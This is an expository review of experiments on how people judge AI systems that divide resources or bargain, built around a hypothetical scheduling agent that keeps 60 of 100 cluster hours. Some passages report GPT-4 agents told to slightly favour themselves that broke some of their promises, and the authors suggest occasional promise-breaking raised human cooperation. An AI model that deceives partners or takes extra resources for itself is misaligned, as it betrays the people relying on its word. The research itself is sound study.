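*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. In the study, 929 people in Germany imagined an AI system that assigned tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences, waited while the system supposedly collected the answers of 40 others, and learned whether they had got their first choice. They got it in two of the four scenarios, chosen at random. One group received no explanation of how the system decided, another received a short list of the factors it weighed,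 and a third received a technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

Getting the preferred option was the strongest predictor of every rating. It raised ratings of distributive fairness, as expected, but also of procedural fairness, trust in the system, acceptance of the decision and willingness to use the system again. These scenarios can't settle how far people's judgments follow their own interests more generally. The explanations had no overall effect. Esch and colleagues' Bayes factors show that, for every rating, the data were roughly 300 times or more as probable without an effect of explanation as with one. Perhaps participants didn't care how the system worked, or perhaps they wanted to know why they had missed out on a particular place, which none of the explanations covered.

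People who saw a task as more mechanical rated the AI higher on all five measures, in line with Lee's earlier finding. But participants disagreed widely about how mechanical the tasks were. On a scale from 0 (entirely human) to 100 (entirely mechanical), kindergarten places averaged 44 and garden plots 50, with a spread of almost 30 points around each average. The kind of task affected ratings of distributive fairness more when participants had missed their first choice. People who think kindergarten places call for human judgment seem more ready to blame the AI when they are refused one.

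All the allocators in this study were AI systems, so the study can't show that people would have judged a human official differently. A parent who misses out on a kindergarten place may be just as dissatisfied with a municipal office as with an AI. Participants also knew that the decisions would not affect them. The system they saw took three answers and returned an allocation, so it was more like an admissions program than the chatbots most of them had probably heard of by 2025.

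### When the machine favours someone

A reputation for impartiality helps an AI most before people have seen it divide anything. In the Tetris experiment, players could see the inequality as the AI handed out turns, and those who got a tenth of the turns did not rate it significantly fairer than a supposed human.

Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, tracked people's judgments of fairness over the course of a game. In a laboratory, 40 people played Space Invaders, a game of shooting down alien ships, against a robot called Shutter. A second robot, the small humanoid Nao, divided its help between the two players and kept nothing for itself. When it shot down enemies on a player's side, that player's score rose. In the first two-minute round, Nao switched sides regularly. In each of the next two rounds, it spent one full minute,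 either the first or the second, helping only one player. The favoured player was always the participant for half of the people and always Shutter for the other half. Participants earned a $1 bonus for each round in which they beat Shutter.

After each round, participants watched a recording and, at three moments during it, rated from 1 to 5 how fairly Nao had supported them so far. They then rated the round as a whole.

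| When Nao favoured one player | After 5 seconds | After 60 seconds | After 119 seconds | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Second minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

Ratings fell after the minute of favouritism, whenever it came, and did not recover significantly after a minute of equal help. Claure and colleagues had expected late favouritism to lower the overall rating more because people would remember it better, but the timing made no difference. In both rounds, the overall rating was lower than any rating given during the round. The round with equal help received 3.48.

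Trust in Nao fell as well. The researchers distinguished trust in its competence from moral trust, which concerns qualities such as honesty. Moral trust averaged 4.21 after the equal round and about 2.6 after the unequal ones. Trust in its competence was also highest after the equal round, and was higher among participants Nao had favoured (5.00) than among those it had disadvantaged (4.38). The equal round always came first, though, so some of the decline between rounds may have come from participants growing bored or more critical. The drop within each round is better evidence, since it followed the favouritism whether that came early or late.

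The favoured participants gave only slightly higher overall fairness ratings, averaging 2.45 against 1.96 for the disadvantaged, and the difference could be due to chance in so small a sample. When Shutter benefited, 23.4% of the reasons that participants gave for Nao's choices were about bias, compared with 10.9% when the participant benefited. One disadvantaged player suspected that the researchers had programmed Nao to help the other robot every time. That suspicion would make little sense if Nao had favoured a second human player, which this experiment did not test. The Tetris study is closer to Ana and Ben's situation in this respect, though its players rated the allocator only once, at the end.

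The robot study also provides some evidence about one reason people might judge machines more leniently. According to a theory from organisational psychology, people call treatment unfair when it leaves them worse off, whoever is responsible could have acted differently, and it violates a moral norm. If the second condition were essential, people could excuse a robot that only does what its program makes it do. Claure and colleagues asked about all three conditions at each point in the recordings. Answers about being worse off and about norm violation predicted fairness ratings better on their own than when answers about the possibility of acting differently were added. This suggests that people can call a machine's favouritism unfair without first deciding whether the machine had a choice, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 40 participants and no human helper for comparison.

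## Whether people penalise an AI that takes the larger share

The robot Nao helped one player more than another but gained nothing by it. When a scheduler keeps 60 of the 100 cluster hours for its own job, people can also object that it favoured itself. But it is often unclear how much a machine benefits from a larger share. That uncertainty may make people care less about the larger share, or resent it more.

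### When a larger share counts as self-favouring

Let xₐ be the allocator's share and sₐ the share it would have under the agreed standard. The division is self-favouring if xₐ − sₐ > 0, and the difference measures how much it favours the allocator. The agent with 60 hours has 26⅔ hours more than an equal share and 40 hours more than its operator's contribution would entitle it to. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an agent with a faulty scheduling rule can favour itself by accident.

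The definition is harder to apply when the agent has no use for what it keeps. Suppose a program divides £100 with Ana and keeps £80, which then stays in the experimenter's account. The program has £30 more than an equal share, so the division is self-favouring, but nobody is better off for it. If Ana objects because she is £30 short, it makes no difference to her where the £80 went. If she objects to someone else doing better than her, she has no grounds here. She could also argue that a program with no use for money has no claim to any, in which case its fair share is zero and even an equal split favours it. (When a program plays on someone's behalf, as in the games with over 3,000 people that PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes, a person gets the money and the difficulty disappears.)

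An agent may also need the resource to finish a task for others. Suppose 45 of its 60 hours go to cleaning a data set that all three jobs need. If 15 of those hours count towards each job, the agent has used 30 hours for itself, slightly less than an equal share, and Ana and Ben have used 35 each. But the cluster's log still shows 60, 20 and 20, so Ana can recognise this only if she knows what the hours were for and believes the cleaning needed all 45. If 30 hours would have been enough, she could count the other 15 as the agent's own use. The agent would then have 40 hours to her 30, and the division would be self-favouring.

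Finally, the agent's larger share may raise the total. If its job produces faster software that lets Ana and Ben each do 40 hours' work in 20, they both get more done than they would with an equal share of 33⅓ ordinary hours. The agent still favours itself by the standard of equality, because it has 60 of an effective 140 hours and an equal share would be 46⅔. Most of Gates and colleagues' participants gave priority to whoever got least when they chose drinks for two guests. People who apply that priority here should accept the agent's larger share unless a smaller one would have produced the same software.

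The case is different if the agent's job is worth more per hour but Ana and Ben gain nothing from it. Giving the agent more hours still raises the total, so someone who cares only about the total would give it all 100. By that standard, an agent that keeps 60 takes less than it should. Total benefit is therefore a risky standard to agree on with an agent that estimates the value of its own work.

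People accept some reasons for taking a larger share. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, 200 participants received offers from an on-screen avatar on how to divide what the two of them had earned. Participants accepted 25% of offers that gave them a tenth of the earnings and 99% of equal ones. They accepted more offers when the avatar had contributed more to the earnings, and fewer when they had contributed more themselves. People would probably show some of the same tolerance towards an agent whose operator supplied most of the shared machines.

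### What a low offer is worth

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for how much a division is worth to someone who dislikes inequality. For two players, i and j, with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, it is:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term is player i's own payoff. The second is a penalty that applies if the other player has more, and the third is a penalty that applies if player i has more. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which fits the formula to the choices of language models, calls α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. According to *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), typical estimates for people are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, so people mind being behind much more than being ahead.

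Suppose a proposer offers 20 out of 100 and keeps 80, and the responder's α is 0.5, a little below the usual range. The proposer is 60 ahead, so the offer is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 to her. Rejecting it is worth 0, so she rejects it. Now suppose the proposer is a machine and its lead bothers her only half as much, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The offer is then worth 20 − 0.25 × 60 = 5, and she accepts it.

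More generally, let w be the weight she gives to a machine's lead relative to a person's. The lowest offer out of 100 she will accept is 100wα / (1 + 2wα).

| Responder's α | Human proposer (w = 1) | Machine's lead counts half (w = ½) | Machine's lead counts double (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 17 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 27 | 19 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 33 | 25 | 40 |

All of these responders would reject an offer of 20 from a person. If a machine's lead counts half as much as a person's, two of the three would accept the same offer from a machine. Experiments with offers of about this size should therefore detect even moderate leniency towards machines. If w is zero because the responder thinks nobody gets the machine's money, she accepts any offer above zero.

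The formula depends only on payoffs, but people's rejections also depend on other things. *Reciprocity models revisited* describes twelve games in which responders could face the same proposal, 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, but the proposer's other options differed. Rejection rates for this proposal differed between games, though they would have been similar if only payoffs mattered. One explanation is that responders judged how kind the proposer had been, given the alternatives. A program that draws its offers at random has no intentions to judge, so someone who rejects offers to punish unkindness should accept more low offers from a program than from a person, even if inequality bothers her equally in both cases.

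Anger is another possible motive. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* contrasts responders who want a more equal outcome, or want bad behaviour punished, with responders whose anger overrides their self-interest. But in two studies that *Rejecting unfairness* reviews, participants rejected unfair offers about as often on behalf of a third person, when their own payoff was not affected, as for themselves. If people object to inequality in itself, they should also reject some unequal offers from a machine.

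### How often people reject a machine's offer

According to Gröndal and colleagues, researchers long thought that responders reject significantly fewer offers when they believe they are playing against a computer. *Money talks*, a 2014 experiment, is a clear example. While lying in a brain scanner, 28 people received 24 offers of either half or a fifth of the money. Half of the offers supposedly came from earlier participants and half from a program that generated them at random, but the experimenters had set them all. Participants rejected 34% of the human offers and 18% of the computer's. When the offer was unfair, they rejected 60% of the human offers and 34% of the computer's.

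These numbers imply that participants rejected about 8% of equal splits from humans and 2% from the computer, a difference that was not significant. Participants penalised unfair splits from both, with rejections rising by about 52 percentage points for humans and 32 for the computer. They rejected a third of the computer's unfair offers even though they thought it was choosing at random, so no one had treated them badly or would learn anything from the rejection. This could reflect a dislike of inequality, or habit, since human and computer offers came in the same session.

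*Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (Alexopoulos, Pfabigan and colleagues, 2013) found almost no difference in how often people accepted offers from a computer and from a person. The experiment involved 36 students in Vienna, seated in pairs in the same room. A proposer, either a computer or a person whose photograph the students had seen, divided €12, €15 or €18 between the proposer and the two students. One student could accept or reject the division for everyone, and the other had no say. The responders accepted 52% of the human offers and 53% of the computer's.

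The table shows what percentage of each type of offer the median responder accepted. A "low" share was less than 15% of the money, and the proposer always kept at least a third.

| Responder's share | Other student's share | Human proposer | Computer proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | A third | 100 | 100 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 2 |
| Low | A third | 33 | 29 |
| A third | Low | 52 | 67 |

Of these games, the one in the last row is most like Ana's decision whether to veto for Ben's sake. The responder was offered a fair third, and rejecting the division also meant that the other student lost the little he would have had. The median responder still rejected almost half of these divisions from human proposers and a third of those from the computer. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't easily account for this. With more than two players, it averages the gaps between a player and each of the others.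 If the proposer keeps 57, the responder gets 33 and the other student gets 10, the offer is worth about 24 to a responder with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, far more than the zero she gets by rejecting it. Some responders evidently wanted to stop the proposer from gaining at the other student's expense, even when the proposer was a computer.

The last row also suggests leniency towards the computer, but only weakly, because individual responders varied so widely. Leniency couldn't show up in the second row because nearly everyone rejected those offers, whoever had made them. The experiment therefore can't rule out a difference as large as the one in *Money talks*. Brain recordings from the same students did differ between the proposers. About a quarter of a second after an offer appeared, the signal varied with the fairness of a human's offer but not detectably with that of a computer's.

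Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, found no general difference either. They told players that the algorithm imitated human behaviour, that it maximised its gains, or nothing about it. Players treated the three algorithms alike, and treated them like a human opponent unless the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

A newer experiment found that people treated an AI more harshly than a human when it offered them the smaller share. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur and colleagues, 2025) used a 21-round ultimatum game in which some offers gave the responder less than the proposer and others gave the responder more. Participants were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI than from a human, and they reported feeling worse after it. When the offer was advantageous, they were more likely to reject it if it came from a human.

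### Why the results conflict

The program in *Money talks* supposedly chose its offers at random, whereas an "AI counterpart" in 2025 probably sounds like something that could have offered more. People who judge a proposer by what else it could have offered would then treat the AI's low offers more like a person's, which would remove the leniency. This wouldn't explain why they are stricter with the AI, unless they also expect better behaviour from it than from a stranger.

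The word "AI" alone also doesn't seem to make people strict. TechRound, a technology news site, reports on an experiment in which people could take an offer of $0.10 or get nothing. When the offer supposedly came from an AI, 49.2% took it, compared with 37.5% when it came from a human. A news report is weak evidence, but the difference is in the same direction as in the older results.

Repeated offers may also affect how often people reject. In *Money talks*, participants believed that each human offer came from a different person and that the computer's offers were random, so they had no reason to expect a rejection to improve the next offer. Someone who receives 21 offers from an AI may suppose that it learns, and reject low offers to teach it to offer more. Those rejections would be a sensible strategy rather than a sign of stronger feelings about fairness. But Borthakur and colleagues'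 participants also reported worse feelings, which suggests that strategy doesn't fully explain their rejections.

Heart rate data from those participants are consistent with this. Their rejections of low offers were more closely related to heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, when the offers came from an AI. Psychologists often use this measure as an indicator of how well someone regulates their emotions. Borthakur and colleagues propose that self-regulation plays a larger part in responses to AI than researchers have recognised. The correlation can't show whether emotion caused the rejections.

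Their two main results are hard to explain with a single weight on the machine's payoff. If people just cared less about what a machine gets, they would accept more of its advantageous offers, as they did, but also more of its disadvantageous ones, which they did not. A different standard of fairness would explain both results. Suppose people think that a machine with no use for money deserves 20 out of 100 and that they deserve 80. An offer of 40 is then 40 less than they think they deserve, though it is only 10 less than an equal share, and an offer of 80 is exactly what they think they deserve. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by asking people what share would be fair for the AI before showing them any offers. If it is right, an agent that divided the cluster's hours equally with Ana and Ben could seem greedy to them.

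People who are stricter about the share a machine takes don't necessarily blame it more. In four experiments with 2,425 people, *AI-induced indifference* found that participants blamed an AI less than a human for an unfair allocation. After an unfair allocation by an AI, they were also less likely than after one by a human to pay to punish a different, human player who had been unfair. A responder can reject a machine's offer because she finds the outcome unacceptable, without thinking that the machine has done wrong.

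The machines in these games also differ from the cluster agent because they had no evident use for the money they kept, unless a person received their earnings. The agent uses its share to run a 60-hour job while Ana and Ben wait.

### An agent that slightly prefers itself

The most detailed evidence on how people respond to a self-interested language model comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players don't divide a shared resource. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common textbook version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people in such games, a gap researchers call the machine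 penalty. It differs from a penalty for self-favouring because people can apply it to a machine that hasn't taken anything.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities and assigned 144 to each of eight conditions. The students played ten rounds for money, each with a new partner, and earned 63.4 yuan on average, including a fixed fee. Before choosing, partners exchanged two messages each. In half the conditions, participants knew whether they were playing humans or "intelligent machines", and in the rest they knew only that their partners could be either.

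Each machine was an agent built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with one of three personas. The selfish agent was to maximise its own interest, and the cooperative agent was to help its human partner. The fair agent was to balance its own interest with the collective interest while slightly prioritising its own. The prompts did not specify which option to choose, or whether to make or keep promises.

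When participants knew what their partners were, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with selfish ones. The main results were the same when participants didn't know.

Most conversations ended with both sides agreeing to cooperate. In conversations with agents, this happened 80% to 88% of the time, most often with fair agents. The next table shows how often each side then broke the agreement. It also shows participants' guesses about what others in their condition were doing, with a 10-yuan bonus for a correct guess.

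| Partner | Partner broke the agreement | Participant broke the agreement | Average guess of others' cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45.2% | 45.2% | 37.2% |
| Fair agent | 9.6% | 56.8% | 53.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| Selfish agent | 71.7% | 79.2% | 22.4% |

Participants exploited the cooperative agents, which never broke their word. More than two-thirds of the time, participants promised to cooperate with these agents and then defected. Yet they rated the agents as more trustworthy, likeable, cooperative and fair than human partners. A developer who looked only at the ratings would think the agents were excellent and miss how badly people treated them.

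Participants had good reason to expect the selfish agents to break their promises, and they defected to protect themselves. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) also found both kinds of defection in a prisoner's dilemma with 402 participants, who exploited some AI partners and distrusted others. Low cooperation with a machine therefore doesn't always mean that people think it took too much.

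The fair agents' success is less complete than the paper's title suggests. They kept about 90% of their agreements, while human partners kept 55%, yet participants broke more of their agreements with fair agents (57%) than with each other (45%). Overall cooperation rates were similar partly because people reached agreements with the fair agents more often. A machine apparently had to be much more reliable than a person to get about the same cooperation, so some of the penalty remained.

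Wang and colleagues also argue that the fair agents did well because they broke some promises. Across the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. According to the curve the researchers fitted, people cooperated about 32% of the time with an agent that never broke a promise, about 37% with one that broke 18% of its promises (the peak), and about 19% with one that broke 72%.

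The effect may also not come from betrayal. The agents that never broke a promise include all the cooperative ones, whose persona and messages differed from the fair agents' in other ways, and no condition varied only the rate of broken promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respect a partner who is willing to cooperate but won't be taken advantage of. Their human annotators found that fair agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome, which fits this account. Participants cooperated more with agents they thought intelligent, but perceived intelligence correlated only weakly with broken promises (0.11).

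Participants' beliefs about other participants predicted their cooperation better than their opinion of the agent did. Those who played fair agents thought that 54% of other participants' choices were cooperative, while those who played humans thought that 37% were. Perceived fairness also predicted cooperation with agents, but perceived trustworthiness predicted cooperation only between humans.

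None of this shows that people would let an agent keep 55 of 100 hours. In a prisoner's dilemma there is no fixed sum to divide, and two players who cooperate usually get the same payoff. A fair agent that kept its word therefore took nothing extra from a partner who kept theirs. Participants also never read the instruction telling the agent to prioritise its own interest slightly. They saw its messages and choices, and it mostly did what it had promised, whereas in a division they would see it take the extra five hours every time.

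### How general the weaker response to machines is

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared how people responded to a human partner with how they responded to a machine that performed equally well.

| Response | Towards machines, compared with humans |
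|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in dictator games | Less, by a medium to large amount |
| Moral engagement, such as acting morally or feeling guilt | Less, by a small to medium amount |
| Holding the partner responsible for outcomes | Less, by a medium amount |
| Strategic choices in economic games | No significant difference |
| Trust | No significant difference |

The results support a machine penalty in some situations, but not a general one. People give less to machines and feel less guilty about how they treat them. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, their β is lower when the other player is a machine. This fits Borthakur and colleagues' finding that people readily accept generous offers from an AI. But when each player's payoff depends on what both do, as in the ultimatum game, people on average treat machines much as they treat humans. Wang and colleagues, however, describe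 the machine penalty as a consistent finding in economic games.

An average near zero could hide strict and lenient results that cancel out. If so, the results on strategic choices should vary more than chance would predict, but Zhou and colleagues found no significant sign of this. The experiment by Borthakur and colleagues came too late to be included. It is a single result that differs from fairly uniform earlier findings, so it needs replication before anyone concludes that people have become stricter with AI.

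Zhou and colleagues found that people liked machines less than humans, especially in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Wang and colleagues' participants liked the fair and cooperative agents more than their human partners. The requirement of equal performance also helps to explain this difference, because those agents kept their promises far more often than the humans did. People may start with a lower opinion of machines and still prefer one that treats them better.

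The meta-analysis covers many kinds of machine, including simple rule-based programs and robots that a person was secretly controlling. It leaves out studies of people who only watched an interaction, so it doesn't show how an administrator reading the cluster's log would judge the agent.

People don't always give machines less than humans, either. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues asked 500 people to distribute resources to human and AI agents that had supposedly estimated numbers of dots. Participants divided the resources in much the same way for both, giving more to agents whose decisions had matched their own. The researchers had expected them to discriminate more against the AI.

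## When the AI's share goes to another person

When a responder rejects an AI's offer, the AI loses its share too, and how much that matters depends on who would have received it. Suppose again that Ana can veto the 60/20/20 division of the cluster. If the agent's job is an automatic test whose results nobody will read, her veto hurts only her and Ben. If the job belongs to Carla, a colleague who had no say in the division, the veto also takes 60 hours from someone who did nothing wrong. If it belongs to the operator who put the agent in charge, the veto takes those hours from the person who arguably caused the problem. These cases are easy to confuse because an AI makes the offer in all of them.

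The table shows what a rejection destroys in a two-player ultimatum game where the AI offers 40 of 100 points.

| Who would get the AI's 60 points | Responder's loss | Other people's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | None |
| A participant with no part in the offer | 40 | 60, borne by a bystander |
| The user or firm the AI acts for | 40 | 60, borne by whoever delegated the decision |

Responders with different motives choose differently in these cases. A responder who minds having less than other people has no reason to reject the offer if nobody gets the 60 points. One who wants to punish unfairness has a human target only if the AI acts for a user or firm and she holds them responsible for its offers. One who doesn't want to hurt bystanders should be most willing to accept when an uninvolved participant would get the points.

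### Bargaining with GPT-5.4 in Osaka

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) compared an AI whose points went to nobody with one whose points could go to an uninvolved participant. The researchers ran the experiment in March 2026 with 78 people at the University of Osaka, mostly students, with 26 in each of three treatments. Everyone played ten rounds and switched between roles at random.

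In each round, two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first mover made an offer. If the second mover rejected it, she made a counteroffer, and if the first mover rejected that, he made a final offer. If she rejected the final offer, both got nothing. With each new stage, the first mover's points fell to 0.6 of their previous value and the second mover's to 0.4.

Working backwards shows what two players who cared only about points would do. In the third stage, the first mover could keep nearly all 100 points, which would be worth 100 × 0.36 = 36 to him. The second mover would therefore have to offer him 60 in the second stage, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. She would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So the first mover needs to offer her only 16 at the start, but almost nobody in the experiment offered that little.

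In one treatment, participants bargained with each other. In another, they bargained with an agent built on GPT-5.4, knowing that its points would not affect anyone's pay. The third treatment used the same agent but paid participants differently. Half of the time, a participant received 40 yen for each point she had earned in a randomly chosen round. Otherwise, she was paid for the points that an AI in her role had earned against another participant. Points that one participant left to the AI could therefore increase another participant's pay.

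| | Human opponent | AI, no beneficiary | AI, possible human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal opening offers, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that participants accepted | 87 of 102 (85.3%) | 111 of 129 (86.0%) | 123 of 126 (97.6%) |
| First mover's average share of both players' earnings | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

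Responders accepted unfair offers from people at almost the same rate as offers from an AI whose earnings could not benefit a person. When they could, acceptance was 11.6 percentage points higher. The two AI treatments are easy to compare because GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. Bargaining also ended sooner when a person could benefit, after an average of 1.10 stages, compared with 1.22 when no one could.

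The difference in acceptance reflects 18 rejections in one treatment and 3 in the other. A simple test puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance below 0.1%, but it treats each person's roughly five decisions as independent. A regression that accounts for repeated decisions by the same person still shows an effect, but with much less certainty (coefficient 1.11, standard error 0.49). With 26 people in each treatment, a few participants who rejected repeatedly could have produced much of the gap.

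Responders could not gain by rejecting the AI's usual offer of 40 points, because even all 100 points in the second stage would have been worth only 40 to them. In the treatment without a beneficiary, responders who rejected an offer proposed on average to keep 81 points and leave the AI 19. If the AI had accepted, they would have ended with about 32 points instead of 40, and the AI with 12 instead of 60. They were willing to give up about 8 points to reduce the AI's share by 48, even though the AI couldn't use the points.

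Participants accepted offers from a human less often than offers from an AI whose points went to another person, even though rejecting either kind of offer took points from a person. People may be more reluctant to take points from someone who merely benefits from an unfair division, as the AI's beneficiary did, than from someone who chose it. The comparison is only suggestive, because human offers varied more than the AI's and Fu and colleagues compared each of these treatments only with the one where nobody got the AI's points.

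The payment rule complicates the result. When there was a beneficiary, a participant's own points counted only half of the time, so each point she gave up cost her 20 yen on average instead of 40. That made rejection cheaper, so it can't explain why people rejected less. But participants might also be paid from the AI's earnings, so they had a reason to want others to accept its offers. Some may have accepted as part of an unspoken bargain in which everyone gains if nobody rejects. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 participants said they had known that the AI's earnings could affect someone else's pay, but 15 said this had not influenced their decisions much.

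Participants did not see the AI itself differently when its share went to another person. Their answers to ten questions about the AI, including whether it had intentions and deserved fair treatment, did not differ significantly between the two AI treatments.

As the session went on, participants began to treat people differently from the AI without a beneficiary. In the last five rounds, they were significantly less likely to accept an unfair offer from a person than from that AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that with experience, participants came to see low offers from people as deliberate. Participants who had bargained with people also reported more anger and disappointment, and more of them said they had retaliated against unfair offers.

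### Why responders reacted and proposers did not

The beneficiary barely changed participants' own opening offers. After adjusting for participants' characteristics and the round, offers to the AI were 0.2 points higher (standard error 1.7) when it had a beneficiary. Offers to humans were 3.8 points higher than offers to the AI without a beneficiary.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between proposers and responders to first-mover advantage. Proposers move first and lose less from delay, so they can demand more. The researchers argue that concern for a human beneficiary was too weak to make proposers give up this advantage. Responders had no such advantage, and their choice to accept or reject an offer directly affected what a beneficiary might receive.

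This may be right, but the experiment can't test it because all treatments used the same discount factors. Fu and colleagues call for experiments with other discount factors. They also found that the first mover's advantage was larger against the AI, but part of that difference comes from participants offering the AI less, which is the behaviour that needs explaining.

A simpler explanation is that generosity costs a proposer money but often costs a responder nothing. A proposer must give up one of his own points for each extra point he gives the beneficiary. A responder who accepts 40 points usually earns more than she would by rejecting them, and she also protects the beneficiary's 60. If this is the whole explanation, proposers should still ignore the beneficiary when delay costs both players the same. If Fu and colleagues are right, a weaker first-mover advantage should make proposers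 offer more when a person benefits.

### Whether the earlier experiment agrees

Ozkes and colleagues also gave some algorithms a human beneficiary in single-offer ultimatum games. They found that people were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when a person received the algorithm's earnings. Both experiments suggest that the beneficiary matters, but their results differ on how.

A player in a one-offer ultimatum game can give up a payoff by offering more than necessary or by rejecting an offer. If proposers in the earlier experiment gave more, they differed from the Osaka proposers, who offered the AI about the same with and without a beneficiary. If responders rejected more, they did the opposite of the Osaka responders. When nobody benefited, the Osaka proposers offered less to the AI than to a human, whereas Ozkes and colleagues found no general difference.

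Different offer sizes could lead to more rejections in one experiment and fewer in the other. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder with an α of 0.5 accepts an offer of 20 out of 100 if nobody gets the rest, but rejects it if a person does. She accepts an offer of 40 either way, because it is worth 40 to her without a beneficiary and 30 with one. Concern for the beneficiary could then remove any remaining urge to punish the AI. A human beneficiary might therefore make people more tolerant of slightly unfair offers and less tolerant of very unfair ones. GPT-5.4 almost never made a very unfair offer in Osaka, so that experiment can't test this idea.

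Some people avoid bargaining with an AI altogether. In an experiment with 480 participants, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022, *For What It's Worth*) let responders choose between a human opponent, a human with an AI adviser and an autonomous AI system. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, many preferred a human opponent even when that choice cost them money. Acceptance rates measured when researchers assign people to an AI may therefore overstate how willing the public is to deal with one.

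### What people consider appropriate for a delegated model

The Osaka beneficiary had not asked the AI to bargain. Niszczota and Antoniou studied the more common arrangement, in which a person delegates the decision to a language model. Besides the 1,153 British raters of dictator-game splits, they recruited 1,505 Americans to rate how socially appropriate it would be for the responder in a $10 ultimatum game to reject each of eleven offers, from $0 to $10. One group read about two people playing, another about an LLM making offers for a person, and the last about an LLM responding for a person.

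Both experiments measured perceived norms on Krupka and Weber's four-point scale, which the researchers coded from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), with neighbouring answers two-thirds of a point apart. They tested seven hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Finding |
|---|---|
| The most appropriate dictator-game split gives the recipient more when an LLM decides | Not supported: an equal split rated highest for both |
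| Splits by an LLM are less appropriate than the same splits by a person | Supported |
| That drop is larger for splits that favour the dictator | Supported |
| Rejecting a person's offer is less appropriate for an LLM than for a person | Not supported: no significant difference |
| Rejecting an LLM's offer is more appropriate than rejecting a person's | Supported overall, but only because of offers above $5 |
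| Any drop for LLM responders is larger for low offers | Not supported |
| Any rise for rejecting an LLM's offers is larger for low offers | Contradicted: the rise was larger for high offers |

The next table gives average ratings from the researchers' regressions. Amounts are in pounds for the dictator game and dollars for the ultimatum game.

| Amount given or offered | Person makes the split | LLM makes the split | Person rejects a person's offer | Person rejects an LLM's offer | LLM rejects a person's offer |
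|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.85 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.59 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.18 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.59 |

In the dictator game, ratings fell most for giving £4. The drop was 0.21 points, about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on the scale, and it moved the average from slightly appropriate to neutral. Ratings fell almost as much for the equal split, which favours nobody, so people seem to object partly to letting a model decide at all, and only partly to the model giving too little.

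The instructions for this game also left unclear who would get the money. Participant A had delegated the task, but the answer sheet listed the amounts as going to the model ("LLM A gets £10"). Some raters may have imagined a greedy program and others a greedy user. Nearly twice as many people considered giving away all £10 the most appropriate choice for the LLM as did for a person. That would make sense if they believed the money would go to the model and that a program had no claim to it.

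The ultimatum game's instructions stated clearly that Participant A would receive the money if the responder accepted. Raters thought rejecting a low offer was about as appropriate when it came from the LLM as when it came from a person. Unlike the Osaka responders, they did not treat harm to the human beneficiary as a reason to be more lenient. This may be because the beneficiary had chosen to delegate, so raters treated the LLM's offer as the beneficiary's own.

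Raters also thought it could be appropriate for an LLM to reject offers on behalf of the person it represented. The regression estimates are slightly lower for some low offers, but none of the eleven differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to object that a tool should not punish anyone, but they conclude that people accept machines as enforcers of fairness. An LLM responder is in an easier position than the cluster agent, though, because it reacts to someone else's division instead of setting its own share.

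### Loyalty to the user and fairness to the other side

An agent that represents someone has to decide how far to favour that person. The argument for loyalty is that the cluster's operator uses an agent to get his own work done, and the hours it could give away are partly his. If it offers Ana more than she would have accepted, it gives away his resources without asking him. Ana can look after her own interests or send her own agent. Buyers and sellers already expect each other's representatives to favour their own side, and few people would keep an agent that regularly conceded more than it had to.

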